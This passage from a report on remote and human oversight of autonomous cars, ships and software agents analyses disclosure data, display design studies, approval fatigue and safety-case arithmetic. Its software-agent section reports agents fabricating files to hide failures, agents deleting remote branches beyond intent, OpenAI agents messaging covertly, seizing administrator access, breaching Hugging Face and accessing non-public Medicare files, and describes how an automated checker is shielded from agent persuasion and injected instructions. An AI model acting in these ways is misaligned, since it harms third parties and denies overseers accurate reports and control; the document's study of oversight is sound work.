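Tesla said that answering some of the senator's questions would reveal trade secrets. May Mobility argued that companies measure interventions differently, so comparing their numbers could mislead people. Waymo said that the raw number of requests was not relevant to its cars' performance, because the cars resolve most requests without an answer. Motional disclosed only how the mix of requests had changed. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for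 about 6 per cent. Its cars may have become much better at avoiding obstacles, but without totals we can't tell whether they need less help overall.

Missy Cummings, the engineer who added waiting time to the fan-out formula, has a less charitable explanation. Futurism quotes her as saying that disclosure would show "how not-capable these systems really are". She may be right about the motive, but frequent requests don't necessarily mean a car drives badly. A car that checks with a person before passing any stopped bus would make more requests than a reckless one that never checks.

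May Mobility and Waymo are right that a count of requests alone would be hard to interpret, but that is a reason to publish more detail, including how many answers the cars acted on and how many of those were wrong. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week. If they act on one answer every 1,000 miles, they act on 4,000 answers a week. An error rate of one in 10,000 would then produce a wrong answer about every two and a half weeks, while a rate of one in 100 would produce 40 a week. The NTSB has described one wrong answer, which is consistent with either rate.

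Tesla's three known incidents also don't show how often remote interventions go wrong, because that depends on how many times its operators took control. If they did so 30 times, one intervention in ten led to an incident, compared with one in 10,000 if they did so 30,000 times.

NHTSA's public filing marks the total number of Waymo school bus incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters every week and do better than human drivers. Koopman estimates that the cars are about ten times worse, because Austin had recorded 24 violations by a local fleet of about 200 cars, compared with some 7,000 by drivers in an area of roughly 700,000 people.

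Waymo's figure covers the whole country and leaves out the number of violations. Koopman's comparison is based on the numbers of cars and people, but a robotaxi spends far more of the day on the road than a private car, so it probably meets more school buses. A fair comparison would need to include how often robotaxis and human drivers each met a stopped school bus in Austin, and how often each failed to stop. To judge the remote assistants, we would also need to know how many of the robotaxis' encounters led to a question to an assistant, and how many of the assistants' answers were wrong.

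## Displays that help remote operators understand the situation

Some of the operators in these accidents had information that could have warned them. The Uruzgan crew, for example, received the screeners' report of a child and discounted it. Better displays are designed to make such information harder to miss or misread. Some help people perceive what is there, some show what it means, and others show what the machine predicts will happen next.

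### Perceiving: screens, sound and touch

Schrank and colleagues built a remote assistance workplace with seven screens. The top three show the car's camera views. Below them are the car's technical state, a list of requests and a map, and the remote assistant gives instructions on a touchscreen at the bottom. Each request includes the car's identity, position and problem. Once the assistant accepts it, the workplace also suggests an action, such as "Give Clearance".

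Participants took six to eight seconds to accept a request. They then took about half a minute to clear the car to drive through the puddle, and 45 to 54 seconds to draw a path around a parked vehicle or choose a new route. When they also did the harder of two memory tasks, their average awareness rating fell from 7.6 to 6.0 on a scale from −5 to 13, and their workload rose from 6.6 to 10.3 on a scale from 1 to 21. They rated the workplace 76 out of 100 for usability, which is between "good" and "excellent".

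The results are encouraging for a prototype, but they mostly measure speed and comfort. Participants used only one display, so we can't tell whether its layout helped. The car asked for help every time, so nobody had to notice a problem the car had missed. None of the three scenarios required participants to reject the suggested action. Replacing the puddle with a deep hole in one trial would have tested whether participants were studying the video or just approving the suggestion.

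Researchers at NTNU have gone further in trying to replace what people aboard see, hear and feel. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* describes the NTNU team's Prometheus workstation, which Alexey Gusev and colleagues presented in 2025. It began as a single screen in a van and, after seven rounds of design, had become a cockpit with a 225-degree panorama, sound that seems to come from the right direction, and feedback through touch. The team tested it on an autonomous ferry, milliAmpere1.

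The article reports that these features substantially improved operators' awareness and reduced their mental load, but it gives no sample size or scores and does not mention a test of whether operators detected failures. Because the workstation combines so many features, it is hard to tell which ones helped. Ole Andreas Alsos, who heads the laboratory, describes the aim as "creating presence". Feeling present may help an operator steer, but it does not ensure that they are well informed, and an operator who feels aboard might more easily forget that the cameras have a blind spot.

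In *Remote Supervision of an Autonomous Surface Vehicle using Virtual Reality* (2019), Mårten Lager and Elin Topp compared three ways of supervising an unmanned ship: a display resembling traditional navigation tools, a three-dimensional view on an ordinary screen, and a three-dimensional view in a headset. Both three-dimensional versions had advantages over the traditional one. Since people benefited even without a headset, at least some of the improvement must have come from the view itself rather than from the feeling of presence.

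People can listen to speech while looking at something else. In *Improving Human Autonomy Teaming Efficacy Through a Voice Communication Interface*, Bogg (2022) ran three experiments with simplified simulators of air traffic and drone traffic control. People performed better and made better decisions when the automation spoke to them. A human voice also made them more willing to follow the automation's recommendations, and hearing the reasons for those recommendations kept them from trusting it too much.

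Yet their scores were unusually low on SAGAT, a test in which people answer questions while the simulation is frozen. Bogg takes this as a reason to doubt the test. But people may have made better decisions by following good advice, without understanding the traffic any better. It is similarly unclear whether the vibrating vest tested at Cranfield improved understanding, because its benefits showed up in people's ratings of their own awareness.

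### Understanding: showing limits and relations

A reading often means little by itself. *Advancing maritime technology* (2024), an experiment on monitoring engine rooms from shore, gives the example of an engine whose cooling water is too hot. The engine may have a fault, or the ship may have sailed into warmer water. An operator who sees the sea temperature next to the engine reading can tell these causes apart more easily than one who has to remember to look it up.

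Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed ecological interface design around 1990. Its displays are meant to show the limits of what a system can safely do and how the system's parts affect one another, so that operators can see these things without having to infer them. The name comes from ecological psychology, which studies how people directly perceive what their surroundings allow them to do.

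In this method, the designer first analyses the system at several levels, from its overall purpose through the physical principles it depends on down to individual parts. The designer then follows three guidelines, one for each of Rasmussen's kinds of behaviour. For skilled action, operators should be able to act directly on what they see. For rule-based action, each limit should have a consistent visual cue. For reasoning about unfamiliar problems, the display should show how the levels connect, so that operators don't have to hold the whole system in their heads.

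For example, suppose the ship in the coastal channel is heading north when it detects another ship four nautical miles away, 45 degrees off the starboard bow. The other ship is heading due west, and both are making 11.3 knots. If neither changes course or speed, they will collide in 15 minutes.

An ordinary radar display can list another ship's closest approach as zero miles in 15 minutes. The operator then knows that the present course is dangerous but not which courses are safe. Many ships' radars can test proposed turns, but only one at a time.

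An ecological display could draw the operator's ship as an arrow whose direction is its heading and whose length is its speed. It would then shade every combination of heading and speed that would bring the two ships within a mile of each other. Because the ships in this example have equal speeds and their courses cross at right angles, a turn of a given angle produces a

passing distance = 4 miles × sin(angle / 2)

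ignoring the time the ship takes to turn. A passing distance of one mile requires a turn of 29 degrees, so at the present speed the shaded area extends 29 degrees to either side of north. The operator can immediately see that a turn of 10 degrees would be too little. The arrow also leaves the shaded area if the operator shortens it to 6.7 knots, so slowing down would work without any turn.

The display can also show the shoal a mile to the east. If the ship turns 30 degrees to starboard, it will reach the shoal after 10.6 minutes, about a minute before it passes closest to the other ship. Marking both times along the new course would warn the operator that the ship can't hold that course long enough to pass the other ship. The officer in the channel had to work this out from the chart and the radar. The shaded area could also distinguish turns that the collision rules discourage, such as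 a turn to port across the other ship's bow.

Engineers at Delft University of Technology have built related displays for pilots and air traffic controllers. Some of the most realistic evidence comes from nuclear control rooms. In a study by Catherine Burns and colleagues (2008), licensed operators used ecological, traditional and more modern conventional displays in a full plant simulation. The ecological displays improved awareness in scenarios without a procedure, mainly while operators were detecting the problem, but showed no consistent advantage when a procedure was available.

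This pattern fits the theory, because a procedure already specifies which relations matter. Remote operators are especially likely to need help when no procedure fits, since they step in when the software on a vehicle or ship can't handle a problem. But the result comes from reactor operators with years of training, and a newly hired supervisor ashore might not know how to use a diagram of relations between parts they have never seen.

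### Anticipating: showing what the machine will do

The display of safe courses shows where the ship can go given the sea and the other ship, but not what the ship's own software is about to do. Predictive displays and Porathe's quick-orientation display each show part of that information. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes Jessie Chen and colleagues' general model of what such a display should include. An "agent" here is a robot or program that pursues goals with some independence, and it is "transparent" if people can tell what it is doing and why.

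The model has three levels, adapted from Endsley's levels of situation awareness. For the ship in the channel, they might look like this:

| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's goals, plans and current actions | Slowing to 6 knots and holding course north |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the limits it has considered | The other ship is to starboard, so this ship must give way. The shoal rules out a long turn to the east. |
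| 3 | The outcome it expects, with the uncertainty | Will pass 1.2 miles behind the other ship, or 0.8 miles if that ship slows to 9 knots |

The last row shows why uncertainty matters. A supervisor who saw only "1.2 miles" might turn their attention elsewhere, while one who also saw "0.8 miles" would have a reason to recheck the other ship's speed.

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested how much of this information helps. Participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles, and an agent recommended a best plan and a second choice for each mission. They completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight, outside information, such as intelligence or what the commander wanted, made the agent's recommendation wrong.

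As the display revealed more, people performed better, trusted the agent more, and found the system easier to use, without any increase in workload or response time. In an earlier study by Helldin and colleagues (2014), showing how accurate and uncertain the sensors were helped people classify targets, but it also slowed their decisions and increased their workload.

The 2018 paper also describes an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues with a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants watched for threats while keeping track of the robot on a display. When the display showed the robot's predictions as well as its goals and reasons, participants understood its reasoning and predicted its actions better. They also trusted it more, without reporting a higher workload. The effects were modest, with the choice of display accounting for only about 6 per cent of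 the variation in understanding. Adding the robot's uncertainty to the display brought no further benefit.

Other results were less favourable. In *The Effects of Agent Transparency on Human Interaction with an Autonomous Robotic Agent* (2015), people supervising a simulated robot could match their trust to its abilities, but the added information did not improve their situation awareness. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables*, reviewed five studies of transparency and found that only one had measured situation awareness. Showing the agent's reasons generally improved performance, but the results for trust and ease of use were inconsistent. In Mercado's experiment, trust rose only when the display included uncertainty, while in Selkowitz's it rose with reasons but not with uncertainty.

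The studies used different tasks and displayed uncertainty in different ways, so they don't show whether displaying it is useful in general. It should help when the uncertainty could change the operator's decision, as when a ship may pass uncomfortably close. If the plan would be the same either way, a cue such as a blurred edge around an icon adds little.

Researchers have since tested transparency with mariners. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, van de Merwe notes that plans for remote operation assume supervisors ashore can perceive and understand what they are shown. To test this assumption in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and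 groundings. Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, concludes that transparency affected awareness and performance but not workload, and recommends transparency as a condition for safe supervision.

Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) were more guarded in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*. Their participants preferred information that helped them anticipate what would happen, but the added information did not improve awareness at every level, and participants tended to make decisions passively. A complete, well-explained plan may leave people feeling they have nothing left to work out. That would be close to the passive processing that Endsley and Kiris blamed for poor understanding.

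### Trust and the detection of errors

Transparency is supposed to help people trust a machine when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. A higher trust rating shows only the first effect, and even a higher accuracy score can be misleading.

A new display can raise people's overall accuracy while leading them to accept more bad plans. With Mercado's mix of five good recommendations and three bad ones, always accepting the agent's first choice would be right 62.5 per cent of the time. Suppose, with invented figures, that people using an old display accept 80 per cent of good plans and 40 per cent of bad ones, and that with a new display they accept 95 per cent of good plans and 60 per cent of bad ones. Their overall accuracy would rise from 72.5 to 74.4 per cent.

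The problem gets worse as the agent gets better. If only one plan in 100 is bad, the same change raises accuracy from about 80 to 94 per cent, even though operators have become worse at rejecting bad plans, the one task they were there for. A company that looked only at accuracy would think the new display was a great success. Experiments should therefore report separately how often people accept good advice and how often they reject bad advice.

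In *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022) showed 340 people online videos of simulated automated driving. Most participants also got explanations designed for one of the levels of situation awareness. Trust and workload were both highest when the explanations covered what the car had detected and what it meant. Participants also answered questions about the traffic, but the main measures were trust, workload and satisfaction. They did not have to correct the car, so the experiment can't show whether the added trust was deserved.

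### Overload and fixation

More information can also make performance worse. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied how the amount of explanation affects complacency in people guiding a convoy of robotic vehicles. An agent recommended route changes, either without explanation or with varying amounts of its reasoning. Bhaskara reports that in some of this group's experiments, people performed worse when the agent added more information to its reasons, and she suggests that too much information may overwhelm operators.

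How people access information matters as well as how much there is. The engine-room experiment in *Advancing maritime technology* compared two dashboards that grouped readings by the question they helped answer, such as whether the cylinders were cool enough. One dashboard showed all the readings at once, while the other showed only the most important ones and required a click to see the rest. Sixteen marine engineers took part over video calls, and each monitored four scenarios of nine and a half minutes, with two faults in each.

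In the two easier scenarios, the engineers detected faults about equally well with either dashboard. In the two harder scenarios, they understood the engine's condition better with the full dashboard, found the task less demanding, and detected more faults and did so faster. The researchers had expected people to open the hidden readings only occasionally, when they were still unsure after checking the main ones. Instead, most clicked constantly, which kept their attention around the mouse pointer and gave them an extra task.

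Every engineer looked at least once at the readings that revealed each fault, but some did not realise that the readings had changed. In the harder scenarios, some reported the new value correctly but still judged the system to be healthy, so they had perceived the value without understanding what it meant. Eye tracking alone would not have revealed this problem, because they had looked in the right place.

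The display with more information did better in this study, so the result does not support a warning against showing too much. Only one engineer complained of lasting overload, and nine said the amount of information was about right. The extra load seems to have come from retrieving information that the designers had hidden. That explanation is uncertain, because the harder scenarios contained different faults from the easier ones, and one dashboard may have suited those faults better.

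The engineers were also watching only one engine room. A supervisor of six ships can't study six full dashboards at once, so the display has to hide some of the data. The results suggest showing all of a ship's data together when that ship needs attention, instead of making the operator collect it click by click. The display should also mark what has changed since the operator last looked, because people can miss a change in a number even while looking straight at it.

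### When the data are wrong

None of these displays would reveal the wooden fishing boat if the ship's software had discarded it as wave noise. The ecological display would leave the course towards it unshaded, and the transparent display would show a prediction of safe passage. Showing uncertainty wouldn't help either, because the software calculates uncertainty only for objects it is tracking.

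Mercado's participants could correct the agent because they had information it lacked. When a supervisor has only the software's data, transparency can help them catch a bad decision based on good data, such as a turn towards a charted shoal, but it helps much less in noticing that the data itself is wrong.

A display that shows how measurements relate can expose a false reading if another measurement contradicts it. At Three Mile Island, an indicator light suggested that the relief valve had closed, but the coolant was close to boiling, which operators could see only by combining its temperature and pressure readings. After the accident, US regulators required plants to install a meter that shows how far the coolant is from boiling. A ship's display could compare engine speed, fuel use and speed through the water, so that operators would notice a stuck sensor when the three readings became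 inconsistent.

An ecological display can reveal a wrong reading only if there are enough other sensors to check it against. In their 2004 paper, *Minimal Instrumentation May Compromise Failure Diagnosis With an Ecological Interface*, Dal Vernon Reising and Penelope Sanderson tested ecological displays on a simulated pasteurising plant. With few sensors, the software has to calculate some values from others. These calculated values will fit the rest of the display even when the original reading is wrong, so the display looks more consistent than the evidence justifies.

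There may be no second measurement of the wooden boat, but the display could still show where the ship's sensors are too weak to find such a boat. Suppose that in the present waves the radar can detect a five-metre wooden hull only within 0.7 nautical miles. The display could shade all the water beyond that distance as "not checked for small boats". The supervisor still wouldn't see the boat, but would know that once the radar detects one, the ship will have at most three and a half minutes to react at 12 knots, or seven at 6 knots.

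Such a warning depends on the accuracy of the 0.7-mile estimate, and supervisors might start to ignore shading that covers most of the sea on every rough day. An experiment could test the warning by removing some vessels from the display's data while leaving them in the simulated sea. The number of supervisors who slowed down or asked for another source of information would be a better measure of the display than how much they trusted it.

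## Overseeing software agents through logs and summaries

A software agent is a program, nowadays usually one that runs on a language model, that plans its own steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools such as a web browser. A coding agent, for example, edits files, runs the program it is changing, reads the error messages and tries again. People who oversee software agents learn what the agents are doing almost entirely from symbols on a screen. If they doubt the display, they can't send someone out to look, as a ship's supervisor can, at least in principle.

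Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example based on the company's experience with its coding agent. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project's code). The agent listed the branches on a remote server, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

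A developer overseeing a coding agent can open any file and read the exact code the computer will run, while the triangle on a shore supervisor's chart only estimates where a boat is. But the code doesn't show everything that depends on it. A command to delete a branch looks the same whether the branch is abandoned or holds a colleague's unfinished work, so the command is easy to perceive (level 1) but hard to understand (level 2).

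### More than anyone can read

A software log can keep every command, but overseers miss whatever they choose not to read. With a ship, information can be lost earlier, because the link may be too slow to carry everything the sensors record.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites interviews by Lyu and colleagues in which one developer said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 since coding agents arrived. At 400 lines an hour, reading those changes carefully would take 25 to 50 hours a week. Another participant said that changes were piling up for review because the agents produced code faster than people could check it.

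The case study also cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues (2026), in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a weaker understanding of the code. When they later had to extend the code without the agent, they lost most of their early advantage.

### Records that the agent writes itself

An overseer with too much to read usually turns to a summary, which the agent usually writes. If the agent has misunderstood the request, its summary will probably contain the same misunderstanding. For example, an agent that deleted branches on the remote server might honestly report "Removed 14 old branches", and the user might be satisfied without realizing that the branches were deleted from the server.

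The agent's commands are better evidence, because the software around the agent records them regardless of what the agent writes. Anthropic uses this difference in "auto mode", in which an automated checker approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which are mostly what a human overseer reads. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the checker into a bad decision. It also removes the results that the agent's tools return, since these can contain hostile instructions. In a test on 52 real cases, the checker got worse at spotting actions the user hadn't authorised when Anthropic's engineers left both in. The test was small and changed two things at once, so it doesn't show how much harm the explanations did.

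Some agents' accounts of their work conceal that they failed at the task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research by Guo and colleagues in which agents did this by, for instance, fabricating a file or quietly substituting another source for one they couldn't reach.

Test results may be no more objective than a summary if the coding agent wrote or changed the tests. In that case, "all tests passed" has the same weakness as the valve light at Three Mile Island. It shows that the code does what the agent understood the task to be, which may not be what the user wanted.

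### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues think these conditions do lasting damage to the people who work in them. They argue this in a position paper that draws on other people's research and includes no experiment.

Somebody has to judge what a software agent is doing while it works, because agents can take costly or irreversible actions and nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance. That person is usually also the user, who wants the job finished and has to approve requests, follow the plan and foresee side effects at the same time. Because the requests are frequent and mostly routine, people fall back on quick judgements and stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue.

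As users do less of the underlying work, they lose the skill needed to recognise a bad action, an effect Mitchell and colleagues sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Bainbridge predicted the same loss of skill in process plants.

Finally, they argue that developers may treat approvals as a sign that an agent did well and train later versions to earn more of them. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, this training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which will make the next overseer even less attentive.

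Proposed safeguards include breaks, rotation, regular work without the agent, and requiring reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's. Another proposal is to plant known errors to check whether reviewers catch them, though it comes with a warning that employers could misuse the results to monitor staff.

The paper considers an objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. It argues in response that a search engine gives people a page to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions within a plan already under way. This difference is real but doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Settling the question would require following the same overseers for months, and the paper cites no study that did so.

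### What developers say they do

Much of the paper's evidence about coding agents comes from one interview study. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and all but one used agents several times a week. Passi is an author of both papers, so the interviews are not independent support for the position.

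The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. They rarely watched it work. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and those who did only skimmed it. Some noticed trouble indirectly, because a run was taking unusually long. One developer said that an agent that had gone wrong seldom recovered when corrected, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

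When reviewing, some developers treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, or passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also felt distant from code they hadn't written. One spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change a font size. Each time an agent fixed a mistake, the developers felt they had to review everything again because the agent might have changed something else.

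Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers didn't watch their agents work because they gave them small tasks that finished quickly, so reviewing the result was often enough. One participant, who worked on software that other teams depended on, read and approved every line. The interviews are good evidence of habits among experienced users at well-resourced companies, but they don't show how many errors those habits let through or whether anyone's judgement had declined.

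Other research is more reassuring. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) observed 13 experienced developers at work and surveyed 99. The developers didn't always read the agents' code, but they planned carefully, gave agents only a few tasks at a time and kept complex work for themselves. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) also found that developers concentrated their effort on planning. Some had several agents draft a plan and used the disagreements to find gaps.

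Having an agent plan first is sensible when its output is too long to read, but it works only for people who can judge a plan. The operator in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* used an agent to build a healthcare platform she could not have built alone. She had no formal training in software engineering, and she lacked the skill from the start rather than losing it over time.

### How often people approve, and what they miss

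When discussing approval fatigue, Mitchell and colleagues cite the same Anthropic article, which reports that users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts, the requests an agent makes before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives a figure of 97 per cent.

High approval rates are weak evidence of carelessness. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent of requests, only 0.1 percentage points less than someone who never reads them. Users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than requests, though plans may also contain more to object to. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off, which is stronger evidence than the approval rates.

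To test directly what people miss, Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with an agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Of the 1,053, 143 (13.6 per cent) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

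The automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0 per cent. Of the 116 it missed, the testers caught six. Using the testers as a second check after the automated one would therefore have raised the share caught to only 89.6 per cent.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects, where a deleted file would have mattered to them. The people who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked fastest, in which case fatigue explains only part of the drop.

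Even if the drop is real, it is the smaller part of the problem. Early in a session, before a long stretch of supervision could have dulled their attention, testers already missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands. Most probably never read the prompts closely. The result is much stronger evidence for Mitchell and colleagues' claim that approval prompts are a poor safeguard than for their claim that overseeing makes people worse at it.

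A decline within one session might also disappear after a night's sleep. For evidence of lasting skill loss, the paper relies on other work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres did without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The result is worrying, but the patients before and after may have differed, and the doctors were using AI to find growths, not supervising an agent. The paper also cites weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a task even less like reviewing commands. It contains no measurements of the training effect, which its diagram labels "potential".

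### Whether there is a loop at all

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the word "loop". They trace it to physical control, particularly a drawing by Sheridan and colleagues in which sensors send data to a controller, the controller directs actuators, and a person can join the circuit. They argue that decision systems have no return path. For example, a program that scores loan applications may use data from banks and employers, but its decision goes to the applicant, not back to those sources. A person who signs off on the decision is therefore one step in a one-way process. Calling that person a "human in the loop" makes the process sound as reassuring as a control system, a practice they compare to greenwashing.

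They don't think adding a person reliably improves decisions either. They cite Vaccaro and colleagues' survey of more than 100 studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination did worse on decision tasks but better on tasks that involved creating something.

Their objection fits loan scoring better than coding agents. A coding agent runs a command, reads the result and uses it to choose the next command, which is a control loop in the ordinary sense. A developer who changes the agent's instructions during a task is part of that loop.

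Wilson and colleagues separate control from information, a distinction that applies well to software agents. When an agent can't act without a developer's approval, a developer who clicks "approve" without reading is in the control loop but not in the information loop.

Wilson and colleagues accept that training a model on people's feedback creates a loop, but they point out that nobody designs such loops to provide oversight. Mitchell and colleagues worry most about this loop.

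### Which control-room findings carry over

Almost none of the research on pilots, ships and power stations involved software agents, and some of it applies much better than the rest.

| Finding about vehicles and plants | With software agents |
|---|---|
| People understand less when they follow decisions than when they make them | Carries over, judging by Balepur's experiment |
| People check reliable automation less | Probably carries over, since nearly all requests are harmless |
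| A command accepted is not a command carried out | Carries over to summaries and test results |
| Remote operators miss motion, sound and smell | Does not apply, because nobody had these cues to begin with |
| Delay and compressed video hinder control | Hardly matters, because text is compact and the agent can wait |
| Vigilance declines within half an hour | Uncertain, because answering frequent prompts differs from watching for rare signals |

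The biggest difference between overseeing a ship and overseeing a software agent is how much time the overseer has. A ship that needs help keeps drifting while its operator works out what is happening, but an agent waiting for approval usually does no harm, so the overseer can take an hour to think. Once the agent has permission, it can delete a file in milliseconds, too fast for anyone to take over. The overseer therefore has to step in before the action or afterwards, when the developer can restore an earlier version of the code but can't recall data that the agent has sent to a stranger.

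### Two late discoveries

In 2026, OpenAI twice found out late what its own agents had done. Both cases involved automated runs inside the company, so they concern monitoring records rather than approval fatigue.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, an internal team saw an agent using a shared software store to exchange messages with other agents around 26 May. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and recognised the agents' message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it, and took it offline. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not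 understand what the messages between agents meant, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected. Another internal alert followed on 19 July, but at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. OpenAI connected the intrusion with its agents on 20 July, a week after it ended, when staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and had found the address of OpenAI's store in its own investigation.

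Some OpenAI staff had perceived the important facts weeks earlier but had not understood them or foreseen where they might lead. The people who knew about the message board had not made its importance clear to those in charge. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, so these independent investigators can't say much about why staff let the test continue in June.

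The other discovery took longer. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending accessed non-public files on an Australian Medicare statistics portal, according to the prime minister's account in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, dates the access to the early hours of 19 June in Australia, still 18 June in California. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, up to 55 days later, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

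A person spending one second on each run would need almost 32 years to look through a billion, so software must have done most of the searching. Like the supervisor of the ship that discarded the wooden boat, the reviewers could examine only what the software had picked out.

OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay since August to "validating and investigating the facts". The email went to a public mailbox, where the agency's staff found it almost 36 hours later. Only the wait until August is evidence that OpenAI became aware late, because the company spent the following month passing on what it already knew.

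Hugging Face had itself noticed the intruder, which gave OpenAI something to compare with its own records. Services Australia seems to have learned of the access only from the email, so nothing from outside prompted OpenAI to look. OpenAI could still find the access two months later because the run had left a record.

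## What rules require of remote oversight, and how its reliability is argued

A company that wants to run a ship or car with nobody aboard usually has to persuade a regulator that it will be safe enough. Engineers call the written argument a safety case. It sets out claims about the system and the evidence for each, and often includes the claim that a remote operator will step in if the automation fails.

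*The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, a 2009 paper by the safety engineers Alexander, Herbert and Kelly, treats the human operator as a safety function, a part of the system meant to stop hazards from becoming accidents. Engineers who rely on a relief valve, another safety function, need to know how often it sticks. The paper argues that anyone who counts a person as a safeguard must likewise show that the person will act reliably. It warns against answering every hazard with "It's ok, the operator will prevent that".

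### What an operator adds

Suppose that once every 10,000 hours (all figures here are invented), an autonomous ship meets a hazard its software can't handle, and that the supervisor ashore misses one in ten of these hazards. A hazard then goes unhandled once every 100,000 hours, so the supervisor seems to make the ship ten times safer.

This calculation assumes that the supervisor's failures have nothing to do with the software's. But both may depend on the same sensor data, so a boat missing from one picture can be missing from the other. If 30 per cent of hazards also blind the supervisor in this way, the miss rate is

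0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.37

and an unhandled hazard occurs about once in 27,000 hours. The table shows what would happen if the company then improved either the supervisor or the data.

| Change | Miss rate | Hours per unhandled hazard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 27,000 |
| Supervisor misses half as many visible hazards | 33.5% | 30,000 |
| Supervisor never misses a visible hazard | 30% | 33,000 |
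| Only 10% of hazards blind the supervisor | 19% | 53,000 |

An independent source of information, such as a second radar whose data go straight to the display, would help more than even a perfect supervisor.

Operators can also create hazards, as the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin may have done. If the supervisor causes one every 50,000 hours, the interval falls from 27,000 hours to about 17,500. Without a supervisor it would be 10,000 hours, so having one still helps, but it makes the ship less than twice as safe instead of ten times as safe.

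Alexander and colleagues recommend first analysing a system without the parts that are there purely for safety, including any operator who has only that role. This would help a regulator who is told only that unhandled hazards occur once in 100,000 hours, because that figure could come from very good software, or from mediocre software and an optimistic guess about how many hazards the supervisor would catch.

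They also point out that removing the crew puts fewer people at risk, which leaves some margin for less reliable parts or looser supervision at the same overall level of safety. In their experience, many people try to use this margin repeatedly, although it can be used only once. A driverless taxi has less margin than a cargo ship because it still carries passengers and drives among pedestrians.

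A company also cannot use the miss rates of airline pilots or air traffic controllers for its supervisors, because pilots and controllers interact with their systems far more than supervisors do.

### Estimating how often people fail

Engineers use a family of methods called human reliability analysis to estimate how often people will make errors in a task. The first formal method dates from 1963. An analyst typically divides the work into steps, such as noticing an alarm and finding its cause, and gives each step a probability of error. The analyst then adjusts each probability for working conditions.

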